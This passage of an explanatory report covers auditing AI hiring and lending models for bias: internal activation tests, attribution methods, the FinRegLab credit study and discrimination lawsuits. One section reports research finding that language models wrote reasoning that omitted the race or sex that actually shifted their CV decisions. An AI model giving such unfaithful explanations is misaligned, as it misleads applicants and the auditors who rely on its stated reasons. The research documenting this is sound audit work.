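An internal test can help identify which meaning of a word the model responded to. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically black institutions. The decisions alone can't show whether this was because of race or something else about the colleges, such as their reputation. But editing the race direction, which came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, removed most of the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that the colleges acted as a proxy for race, although the direction might also represent other things the models associate with race.

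An internal difference is harder to interpret when the decisions show no gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with black and white names to Gemma-3 12B. The model approved both groups at similar rates, yet the difference between its average activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. The effect worked mainly in one direction, and another model, Qwen2.5, showed the opposite pattern.

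They conclude that testing outputs is not enough. Their experiment shows that the information about race could change decisions. But it doesn't show that the information has any effect on an ordinary application, because the smallest amount they added was five times the average difference between the groups, and the largest was forty times.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a similar mismatch in three small models: their internal measure of expertise could differ between demographic groups even when their outputs showed no detectable disparity. They derived a direction for expertise by comparing statements from experts and novices. In a version of the 2025 hiring task, pushing Gemma-2 2B's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%.

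The models in the 2025 study passed simple tests but showed large gaps once the prompt changed, so an auditor who finds an internal difference has reason to try more prompts. The difference alone doesn't show that anyone received a worse decision, and a claimant would still need evidence of that.

An expert will also rarely be able to point to one faulty component. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off, one at a time, the hundred internal features most associated with stereotypes in each of three parts of a model. Switching one off changed the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by 0.03% or less on average. Tripathy and Buckmann likewise failed to trace the racial difference in their model to specific features. The signal seems to be spread across many components, which is why editing a direction can work when removing a single component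 doesn't.

### The model's own account of its reasons

Asking the model why it made a decision would be much easier. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might offer that text as an explanation. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where their decisions showed a significant gap, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or sex as a factor. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, and again found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

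In one case, the same CV appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the government and the military. Both explanations described the experience as a strength and mentioned the CV's poor format and a background unusual for a technology company. The explanation for Williams called the skills transferable and recommended an interview despite the format, while the one for Baker gave the format and the government background as reasons to refuse an interview. Either explanation would sound reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

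Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such cases. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it significantly shifts a model's decisions but is cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changes. Using the same collection of CVs, they found unverbalized effects of sex in five of seven models and of race also in five. Most of these effects were 3 to 5 points, and they favoured women and applicants with black-sounding names. They are smaller than the largest effects in the earlier study, perhaps because the models always reasoned before answering.

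Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a factor doesn't necessarily mean that it influenced the decision. In some loan decisions, Grok's reasoning included the applicant's background but described it as irrelevant, and only a paired test could show whether it had affected the decision.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably reduce a gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtle cultural clues, and found that asking for a rationale improved some models and made others worse.

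A model's stated reasons are weak evidence because they are also model outputs and may not describe the computation that produced the decision. Like the explanations lenders owe to individuals, they also concern one applicant at a time, so they don't explain a gap between groups. They are most useful for suggesting what to test. If the stated reason for rejecting Baker is the format of his CV, an investigator can reformat it, resubmit it under both names and see whether the decisions still differ.

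## Checking whether an explanation of the gap is correct

An investigator can test a language model's stated reason for a decision by changing the CV and asking again. Explanations of a gap between groups also need testing, because a wrong one can look as precise as a right one. For the invented credit score, a table attributing the six-point gap to payment record could look just like one attributing it to years at address. Four checks help to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. They are best done in order, because the early ones are easy and there is little point in further testing an explanation that fails them.

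### The total, the reference population and the sample

The parts of an explanation should add up to the measured gap. In the credit score example they do, since 0 + 8 − 2 = 6. If an analyst dropped the minus signs, as importance rankings usually do, the parts would add up to 10 and the mistake would be obvious. The parts can also add up to a different gap from the one being explained. For example, dividing up the six-point gap in average scores doesn't explain the 25.6-point gap in approvals at a cut-off of 65, even though both gaps come from the same formula and applicants.

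Passing this check is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because the total can be right even when the points are assigned to the wrong features. An analyst who gave the 8 points to payment record and nothing to years at address would still get a total of 6. Exact calculations with Shapley's rule always pass when done correctly, so if one fails, there is an error in the arithmetic or the data.

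The result should also hold when the reference population or the sample changes. Changing the reference population makes no difference for a linear formula like the credit score, but it reversed the ranking of the two inputs in the job-and-address rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of such choices and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If the ranking changes with the reference population, the analyst should report both rankings or justify one.

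For a linear score, the sampling error of an input's contribution is easy to calculate:

standard error = effect × √(variance in A / number from A + variance in B / number from B)

Every input in the credit score has a standard deviation of 2 within each group. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(4/50 + 4/50) = 0.4 for each input. The 95% margins of error are about 0.8 points for years at address, 1.6 for accounts and 3.1 for payment record. Payment record has the widest margin because the formula multiplies any chance difference between the samples by 4. An auditor with so few records could easily report that payment record added 2 points to the gap when it adds nothing. With 5,000 applicants from each group, its margin would be about 0.3 points.

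### Agreement between tools

A different tool should give a similar explanation, but often it doesn't. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the inputs in the same order.

Two tools can give different explanations even when both work correctly, for example because they fill in the unknown inputs by different rules. When an auditor has a definite question, however, one answer can be right and another wrong, so Sarpong and Commey go too far in saying that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct. An auditor might ask how much the credit score's gap would change if both groups had the same years at address and nothing else changed. The correct answer to that question is 8 points,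 not 4. The auditor should have both tools explain the same output for the same people with the same reference population, and then see whether the explanations still differ.

Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so explanations of them may differ and both be accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same predictions, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important inputs differed, and in 8.0% the models had none of the three in common. These explanations concern single predictions rather than gaps. Still, an auditor who explains a simple substitute for the lender's model could name inputs that the lender's model hardly uses.

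### Changing an input to see whether the gap changes

The hardest check is to change an input and see whether the gap moves as the explanation predicts. If years at address contribute 8 points, giving every applicant the overall average of 8 years should move the gap from 6 to −2. It does, because A then averages 30 + 20 + 8 + 6 = 64 and B averages 30 + 20 + 8 + 8 = 66. Giving everyone the average payment record leaves the gap at 6, so an analyst who had blamed payment record would discover the mistake.

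When inputs interact, as they do in the job-and-address rule, an input's contribution may differ from the effect of removing it. So the auditor has to work out what the explanation implies for a particular change, preferably before making that change.

To change an input without retraining the model, an auditor can alter the records before the model scores them. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) does this to the disadvantaged group's records in order to narrow the gap. An auditor can also leave the records alone and count some applicants more heavily until both groups have the same distribution of years at address.

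Freezing an input measures its effect alone, but reweighting also includes the effects of whatever is correlated with it. Suppose that within each group, every four extra years at an address come with one more account in good standing. Reweighting A's members until they average 4 years, as B's do, would also reduce their average number of accounts from 3 to 1. A's average score would fall to 30 + 20 + 4 + 2 = 56, and the gap would be −6, compared with −2 when only years at the address change.

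### Testing the tools on credit models

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, worked with researchers at Stanford to test explanation tools on credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2022) covers commercial tools from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. It also covers three open-source tools: SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around a single case) and permutation importance (which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy).

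The credit bureau data covered about 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while a larger neural network and XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, used 652. Four of the companies contributed six more models. The researchers estimated race and ethnicity from names and places, and compared black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones.

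The researchers mainly used two measures of disparity. The adverse impact ratio is the minority approval rate divided by the white approval rate, as in the four-fifths rule. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across the four models. The standardised mean difference is the gap in average predictions divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. It was about 0.56, whereas values near 0.2 are usually considered acceptable. These disparities are probably larger than in real lending, because nobody had revised the models to reduce them.

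The first task was to name the ten inputs that contributed most to the disparity in each model. The eleven methods came from six participating companies and the open-source tools. Only two subtracted the groups' average SHAP values, as Lundberg's method does. Most of the others combined an input's importance with its correlation with race. The task required only the inputs' names, not the sizes of their contributions, so the study couldn't check whether the contributions added up to the disparity.

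The researchers then reweighted the data to give both groups the same distribution of a named input. For XGBoost, this raised the adverse impact ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for an input chosen at random. Equalising the top three named inputs raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random ones. Across all the models, methods that accounted for importance beat random choice about nine times in ten. The three methods that ignored importance beat it in only 19% of the tests with one input.

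A second test changed only the ten named inputs, each in the direction expected to help minority applicants. In the logistic regression, the standardised mean difference fell from 0.57 to 0.05. In XGBoost, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio got worse, from 0.63 to 0.51. In the small neural network, changing ten random inputs worked better than changing the named ones.

Blattner and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests mainly to correlated inputs. Reweighting changes these along with the named inputs, while the second test changes only the named inputs. Ten inputs are also a much smaller share of a model with 652 inputs than of one with 44. In a complex model, the same change can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's.

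### How far the tools agreed

The table shows the average number of inputs that two methods had in common, out of the ten each named. In the last column, inputs count as the same if they fall in the same one of 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency.

| Methods compared | Simple models | Complex models | Complex models, similar inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three in the tests | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
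| Middle five | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Worst three | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The best methods agreed with each other far more than the worst did, so agreement was a useful sign of quality. But even the best three disagreed about four of the ten inputs in the complex models. Some of this disagreement is unimportant, because a lender learns much the same whether a method identifies missed payments after 30 days or after 60. Grouping such inputs improved agreement, although having fewer categories also makes agreement more likely.

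When applied to XGBoost and the larger neural network, the same method found only 3.6 inputs in common on average. This small overlap may reflect a real difference between the models rather than a fault in the method.

### Dropping inputs or searching for a better model

The second task was to recommend models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. For the researchers' models, two of the recommendations were to drop the inputs named as drivers and retrain. A third gave the training records different weights. Three others relied on automated searches, one of which the researchers built themselves by changing what the training procedure minimises:

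total to minimise = prediction error + λ × disparity

λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. Raising it step by step produces a range of models for the lender to choose from. The second search also used another model to detect disparities during training. The third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using group membership, so that someone else could compare the fairness of the results afterwards.

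Dropping the named inputs from XGBoost lowered accuracy and only sometimes reduced the disparity. When the disparity did fall, the loss of accuracy was large. Reweighting the training records changed almost nothing.

The automated searches did much better. They started from models that approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants, if the lender accepted anyone with a predicted risk below 20%. The fairest models from the three searches raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and the white approval rate by 2, 0 and 8 points, which narrowed the gap from 22 points to 14, 11 and 10.

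However, the new models also approved more people who later defaulted. Typically, the adverse impact ratio rose by about 0.10 and AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by about 0.025 from 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.) The improvements largely carried over to a second dataset, in which 28% of applicants belonged to the minority group, compared with 20% in the first.

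The comparison somewhat favours the automated searches, because some of them directly minimised a disparity that the researchers then measured. The researchers also hid many of the inputs' names, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending to choose replacements. In the logistic regression, some recommendations to drop inputs did reduce the disparity, partly because the researchers used an automatic procedure to replace the dropped inputs. Still, none of this suggests that dropping the named inputs would have been a reliable remedy for the complex models.

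### Why a correct explanation can give a wrong forecast

The invented credit score shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender also knows how many years each applicant has been with their bank, which averages 11 in group A and 4 in group B. The current formula doesn't use this input because years at address carries much of the same information and predicts repayment better. If the lender removes years at address and retrains the model, the new formula gives 1 point for each year with the bank. For simplicity, assume the other weights stay the same.

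| Contribution to the gap (invented figures) | Current formula | Address frozen at 8 years | Retrained without address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | 8 | 0 | not used |
| Years with the bank | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Accounts in good standing | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gap | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The 8-point contribution was correct for the current formula, as freezing the input confirmed. But a lender who used it to forecast the new model's gap would expect B to lead by 2 points, when A still leads by 5. The new score would probably also be less accurate, since years with the bank predict repayment less well. Much the same happened when the researchers dropped inputs from XGBoost.

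Correlated inputs can replace a protected attribute in the same way, as they did in Begley and colleagues' retrained model. A search that penalises disparity makes this less likely. Giving weight to years with the bank would widen the gap, so the training procedure would use that input only if the gain in accuracy outweighed the added penalty.

Building a new model is the reliable way to find out what it would do. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes removing an input and measuring again how far the model's errors are concentrated in one group. Shuffling the group labels many times then shows whether the remaining disparity could be due to chance. The paper doesn't treat the result as the input's causal effect.

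Removing one input at a time can still mislead, so inputs that can replace each other should be tested together. In the credit score, the gap would fall by 8 points, to −2, if the lender removed both years with the bank and years at address, and nothing else took their place. Removing years with the bank alone changes nothing, and removing years at address alone reduces the gap by 1 point, so an auditor who tested them separately might conclude that neither matters much.

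### Whether attribution is still worth doing

One could conclude from the FinRegLab study that attributing a gap to inputs is of little use. Most lenders want an explanation so that they can narrow the gap, and the searches narrowed it without one. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) similarly observes that the most powerful ways to improve fairness didn't necessarily begin by explaining the model.

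Attribution explains the model in use and should be judged on how well it does that. If a lender refused someone last year using the old model, what a retrained model would have done doesn't change the reason for the refusal. Finding a better model shows that a smaller gap was possible, which is what a search for a less discriminatory alternative requires, but it doesn't show what produced the gap in the old one.

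This defence has limits. Changing the ten named inputs in XGBoost barely reduced its disparity, and that test used the existing model without retraining it. The study is good evidence that the better tools find inputs that, together with their correlates, account for much of a gap, but much weaker evidence that a short list drawn from 652 inputs identifies separate causes.

Lenders still examine inputs individually. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people working in or around fair lending in the United States. One regulator said that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists, with red for inputs that models may not use. Lenders use these reviews to catch proxies for race and other protected attributes, and a list of inputs suits that purpose. Practices for finding less discriminatory models varied widely between firms. A lender that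 relied on its red list to narrow the gap could make the same mistake as the one that removed years at address.

### Whether an explanation can establish fairness

Developers can also build models in ways that make explanations of them misleading. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make a broader claim. They argue that post-hoc explanations, which analysts compute from a finished model's inputs and outputs, can never certify that the model reasons fairly. In their definition, explanations are fair if they don't depend on group membership among people with the same relevant characteristics:

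P(explanation | relevant characteristics, group A) = P(explanation | relevant characteristics, group B)

They argue that an explanation method uses only a model's outputs for the cases it tests. A fair model and an unfair one could agree on all of those cases and differ on others, so they would get the same explanations. They also argue that each person belongs to only one group, so comparing the explanation someone gets with the one they would get in the other group requires a causal model, matched people or imagined counterparts.

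The first argument doesn't affect the measurement of the gap itself. An auditor with records of every decision can calculate the gap in approvals directly, and any two models that made those decisions have the same gap. Attributing shares of the gap to inputs is less reliable, because most methods run the model on altered records that no applicant submitted, and the two models might treat those records differently. An auditor who can read the model's formula avoids this problem. Popoola and Sheppard's argument covers only methods without such access, and they consider openly readable scorecards much better able to meet their standards.

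Their argument implies that a post-hoc audit doesn't give a lower bound on fairness, although they say it does. An unfair model could pass with the same explanations as a fair one. A failed audit is more informative because it can reveal a real difference in how the model treats people.

The credit score example supports part of the second argument. Applicants with the same three inputs get the same SHAP values whatever their group, so the explanations are fair if all three inputs are relevant. But Popoola and Sheppard's definition doesn't count proxies as relevant. If years at address is a proxy, we should compare applicants who have the same payment record and number of accounts, even if their years at address differ. Among these applicants, years at address adds an average of 4 points to scores in group A and subtracts an average of 4 in group B, so the explanations are unfair.

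Which description is right depends on why members of B move more often and on what a lender may legitimately consider, so no calculation on the score can settle it. Popoola and Sheppard are therefore right that judging whether the score is fair requires assumptions from outside the model. Explaining what produces the gap in a particular formula can require far fewer. For example, anyone who can run the credit score on the applicants' records can confirm that freezing years at address moves the gap from 6 to −2, without assuming anything about why the groups differ.

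## Choosing explanations that can serve as legal evidence

Freezing years at address in the invented credit score gives good evidence that counting them causes a disparity. It doesn't show whether the lender had a good reason to count them, or whether another score would work as well with a smaller disparity.

The table matches five kinds of explanation with five findings that a court may have to make.

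| Finding | Global feature ranking | Gap decomposition | Causal decomposition | Individual counterfactual | Search over alternative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disparity exists | No | No, it starts from a measured gap | No, it starts from a measured gap | No, it covers one person | No |
| A practice or input causes it | Suggests inputs to test | Good evidence, if removing the input confirms it | Shows how the gap arises, if the diagram is right | Shows the effect on one person | Shows the gap in a model built without the practice |
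| A protected attribute or proxy was the reason | May reveal direct use | May reveal direct use, but can't tell a proxy from a legitimate input | Estimates a direct effect, relative to the listed mediators | Best evidence of direct use | Very little |
| The practice is justified | Shows an input's value for accuracy, if it ranks by that | Shows how much needs justifying | Compares gaps in scores and real outcomes by route | No | Shows how much accuracy the practice adds |
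| A better alternative exists | No | Suggests where to look | Suggests where to look | No | Best evidence |

### Whether there is a disparity

None of the five methods can establish that a disparity exists. An expert does that by comparing the groups' results directly, which requires a record of the decisions and of each person's group.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviewed 15 American legal actions over algorithms and found that records of people's group membership were often missing. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union could cite research on racial disparities because federal law requires mortgage lenders to report their data. In a case against the insurer Allstate, the company had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the affected customers.

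Small samples are another obstacle. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest disparity that a sample of a given size could reveal. Suppose an auditor has 50 applicants from each group and the lender approves about half of them. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, so the auditor can't distinguish a gap of less than about 20 percentage points from chance. A finding of "no significant disparity" in such a sample would give the lender almost no defence.

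### Which practice causes it

A gap decomposition is the natural method for showing which input causes a disparity, provided the expert confirms the result by removing the input.

The claimant and the lender may still disagree about what it means to remove a feature. For the credit score, the claimant would hold years at address constant and say that counting them causes eight points of disparity, while the lender would retrain the model without them and say the effect is only one point.

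The claimant's comparison seems better for proving causation because the court is asking how the lender's actual score affected applicants, and the lender never used the other formula. That formula becomes relevant later, when the court considers what the lender could have used instead.

Most claimants do not need a causal decomposition, because neither *Essop* nor *Reyes* requires them to explain why the groups' circumstances differ. It would become more useful if American courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that claimants must rule out outside factors.

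Claimants can sometimes identify an input that may disadvantage a group without seeing the model. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords. They argued that its use of credit history disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely to have poor credit histories. They had good reason to think that a poor credit history lowered the score, but they couldn't calculate from public information how much it added to the gap in scores between groups.

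They also challenged the score's justification, arguing that it wrongly evaluated people with housing vouchers because a voucher guarantees that the landlord will receive rent. If a voucher pays $1,100 of a $1,500 rent (invented figures), the landlord can lose at most $400 a month if the tenant doesn't pay, so the tenant's credit history matters less. Chien and colleagues report that SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders. Because the case settled, no court decided how much of the disparity came from credit history.

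### Whether group membership was the reason

Individual counterfactuals are most persuasive when a system uses a protected attribute directly. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the company settled for $365,000.

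In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, Leben (2023) argues that explanations are valuable to people mainly as evidence of whether a past decision was fair. On this view, treating people differently is fair only if the difference depends on things they could plausibly control. A lender can support its decision by showing that the applicant would have been approved after paying off $2,000 of debt, and that changing the applicant's sex would have made no difference. If changing the applicant's sex would have led to approval, the applicant has evidence of unfairness. Leben considers SHAP values inadequate as evidence because they don't show how much an input would have to change to reverse the decision.

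One objection to counterfactual tests is that nobody can change a person's race while leaving everything else about them the same. Leben replies that the test can instead change the features that best predict race. But in the credit score, years at address best predicts group. Relabelling a member of B as a member of A doesn't change the score, while giving them 12 years at their address instead of 4 adds eight points. Whether those eight points are evidence of unfairness depends on whether years at address is a proxy or a legitimate input, and on how far people control it, neither of which the test can establish.

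Leben acknowledges that fairness to individuals can conflict with parity between groups, and leaves open how to resolve the conflict. A decision that passes this test could still face a disparate-impact claim.

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, are more sceptical. They examine whether explanations computed from a finished model can meet the definitions of discrimination in EU law. They conclude that such methods are often useful but can't guarantee the insights they produce, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fairness. Their conclusion is well supported, because an input's contribution can depend on the reference population, and a developer can shift contributions between correlated inputs without changing the gap.

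A civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, and a European claimant initially needs only facts from which a court may presume discrimination. An explanation can help to meet either standard without being guaranteed correct, if other evidence supports it. The lack of a guarantee is a stronger objection when a defendant offers an explanation that shows no bias as proof that its model doesn't discriminate, since a method that overlooks a proxy would also show no bias.

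Claimants can misuse explanations too. Ferrara describes a test like Mougan Navarro's, in which a second model is trained to predict people's group from their SHAP values. Ferrara takes success as proof that the first model treats the groups differently. The second model would easily succeed on the credit score because the groups' SHAP values for years at address differ so much, even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone. The test would have detected a difference in the groups' circumstances, which is relevant to disparate impact but doesn't prove disparate treatment.

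### The Apple Card inquiry

Regression can also separate the effect of group membership from those of other characteristics. New York's financial regulator used it after customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, discriminated against women. For each complainant, the bank could identify the reasons for its decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. The regulator reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the card's customer service and transparency.

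The meaning of a regression result depends on its control variables, the characteristics that the analyst holds equal between the groups. In the credit score, the estimated difference between A and B would be:

- 6 points with no controls
- 8 points after controlling for accounts in good standing
- −2 points after controlling for years at address
- 0 points after controlling for all three inputs

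All four figures are correct. The zero shows that group membership has no effect of its own, which is relevant to disparate treatment. But if a claimant challenges the use of years at address, controlling for that variable has the same flaw as comparing only applicants who have lived at their addresses for the same number of years.

Chien and colleagues say that the regulator's regression also ruled out disparate impact, but they don't list its controls. If the controls included inputs whose use was open to challenge, the regression tested only for disparities that those inputs didn't explain.

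### Justification and alternatives

An explanation of a gap can show how much a defendant has to justify, but the justification itself needs other evidence. The lender could train one model with years at address and one without, then compare how well they predict repayment. If accuracy hardly changed, the lender would struggle to argue that the input was necessary. Even a large gain in accuracy would help only if the recorded outcome was a good measure of what the lender needed to know. Costs in the health-care program were not a good measure in this sense.

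Plečko and Bareinboim's causal test can add evidence that a model exaggerates a real difference in outcomes, once someone has decided which causal pathways the law should permit.

A working model is the best evidence that a better alternative exists. The homeowners who sued the insurer State Farm asked in their complaint whether equally valid ways of processing claims could reduce the effect on black customers. Computer scientists have good reason to expect such alternatives because many different models can be almost equally accurate, a phenomenon known as the Rashomon effect. But Chien and colleagues say that researchers still lack efficient ways to search these models systematically.

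If an expert searches a thousand models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of its apparent advantage is probably luck, so the expert should test it on records that played no part in the search. Even a model that passes may be slightly less accurate than the original, as most of FinRegLab's alternatives were, and a defendant could then argue that the new model doesn't serve its needs equally well.

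A failed search is weaker evidence because it may have left out the right inputs or the right type of model. A company that looked only at versions of its existing score couldn't conclude that no better alternative existed.

### Inputs or outcomes

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that regulators should run a lender's model on a set of borrowers and examine the prices that different groups would get, rather than rely on inspecting the model's inputs. She simulates algorithmic lending with mortgage data and finds that excluding race and its proxies doesn't reliably prevent disparities. With enough data, a flexible model can reconstruct much of the excluded information from other inputs. Including a protected attribute sometimes reduces disparities.

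The experiments by Begley and colleagues and by FinRegLab support her, since gaps often remained after an input was removed. Using one set of borrowers also makes lenders easier to compare. If a rival's score were identical except that it ignored years at address, its gap on the same applicants would be −2 points instead of 6. The eight-point difference could come only from the formulas, because the people are the same.

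However, an outcome test alone doesn't satisfy the American rule that claimants must identify the practice responsible. It can also miss disparate treatment, as it would in Begley and colleagues' corrected model, which still used sex. The test also requires someone to decide which borrowers count as similar. Gillis's approach therefore suits regulators comparing many complex models, but claimants who have to prove causation still need evidence about particular practices. Chien and colleagues also cite Gillis's later work with Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun on searching for less discriminatory models.

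Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department shows how an outcome standard can work. The department alleged that Facebook's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex. Meta agreed to stop using such characteristics to target these advertisements and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. If, hypothetically, women made up 50% of the eligible audience but only 35% of the actual audience, the system would have to narrow that difference, whatever inputs had caused it. Meta agreed to estimate race from surnames and locations with a version of the method that lenders' analysts use.

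### Mobley v. Workday

Courts have had few chances to choose between these kinds of evidence. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 actions. Their final table lists seven as settled by May 2025, including the Navy Federal action, which they describe as ongoing in the main text. Five were pending, one was closed, one had been dismissed, and the remaining one was the Apple Card inquiry. The table lists no final judgment that an algorithm had discriminated.

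*Mobley v. Workday* has gone further into the evidence on AI hiring than any other case. Derek Mobley applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 and sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

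In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 who chose to join. She reasoned that Workday's ranking of applicants was a unified policy and that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters", according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The standard of proof at that stage was low.

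The parties then argued about who had to hand over evidence. A ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler on 29 May 2026 left the claimants without two important sources. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe it in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*:

- Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday hadn't lost that protection by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.
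- Workday didn't have to produce the records of people who applied to its customers, because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of that data.
- Workday did have to produce its federal reports on its own workforce and its records on compliance as a government contractor. It uses the same AI tools itself, so these documents could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

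Some employers had already told the claimants to get the applicant data from Workday instead. The judge encouraged the two sides to solve this together.

The ruling on bias tests could unfortunately make companies' claims harder for anyone else to check. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that privilege will protect the results. That protection may at least encourage companies to test. In June, Workday told Reuters that its testing confirmed that its tools didn't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claimants have no access to the underlying data.

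Judge Lin has since made two more rulings in the claimants' favour. On 22 June, she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screened out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't bring such claims.

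On 10 November, Workday asked her to stop the case from proceeding on behalf of groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Workday also says the claimants' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

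One of Workday's arguments is an attempt at a causal comparison. It says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. What matters is whether older applicants' chances fell further behind younger applicants' chances when an employer switched the feature on:

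effect of the feature = change in the gap at employers that switched it on − change at employers that didn't

Suppose the gap in interview rates between younger and older applicants rose from 2 points to 5 at employers that switched the feature on, and from 2 to 3 at the others. The feature would account for (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 points of the increase, provided the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both sets of employers. This calculation requires applicants' ages and results from both sets of employers, but not access to the model.

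### What the expert needs

The Workday dispute shows how evidence can be divided among a software company, its customers and the applicants. The table shows what an expert can still do when one kind of evidence is missing.

| Missing evidence | What the expert can still say | What the expert can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How large the gap in decisions is, and which recorded inputs are associated with it | How the model responds when one input changes |
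| Applicants' records | How the model responds to test cases | How large the gap is, or what each input contributes |
| Group labels | A rough estimate of the gap, if names and addresses are available | A reliable gap for small groups, or for attributes that names and addresses don't reveal |
| Version history | What the current model does | Whether the same model made the disputed decisions |
| Training data | Which inputs produce the current gap | Whether errors in the training records contributed to it |

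Experts can easily overlook a model's version history. Suppose the lender halved the weight on years at address after refusing the claimant. The input would now contribute four points and the gap would be two. An expert who examined only the current score would seriously understate the original disparity. Chien and colleagues want better methods for reconstructing old versions from code fragments and deployment records.

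A defendant shouldn't benefit from losing records or never keeping them. CDF Labor Law warns employers that if they don't keep data on disparate impact, a court or agency may infer that it occurred.

### How courts judge an expert's methods

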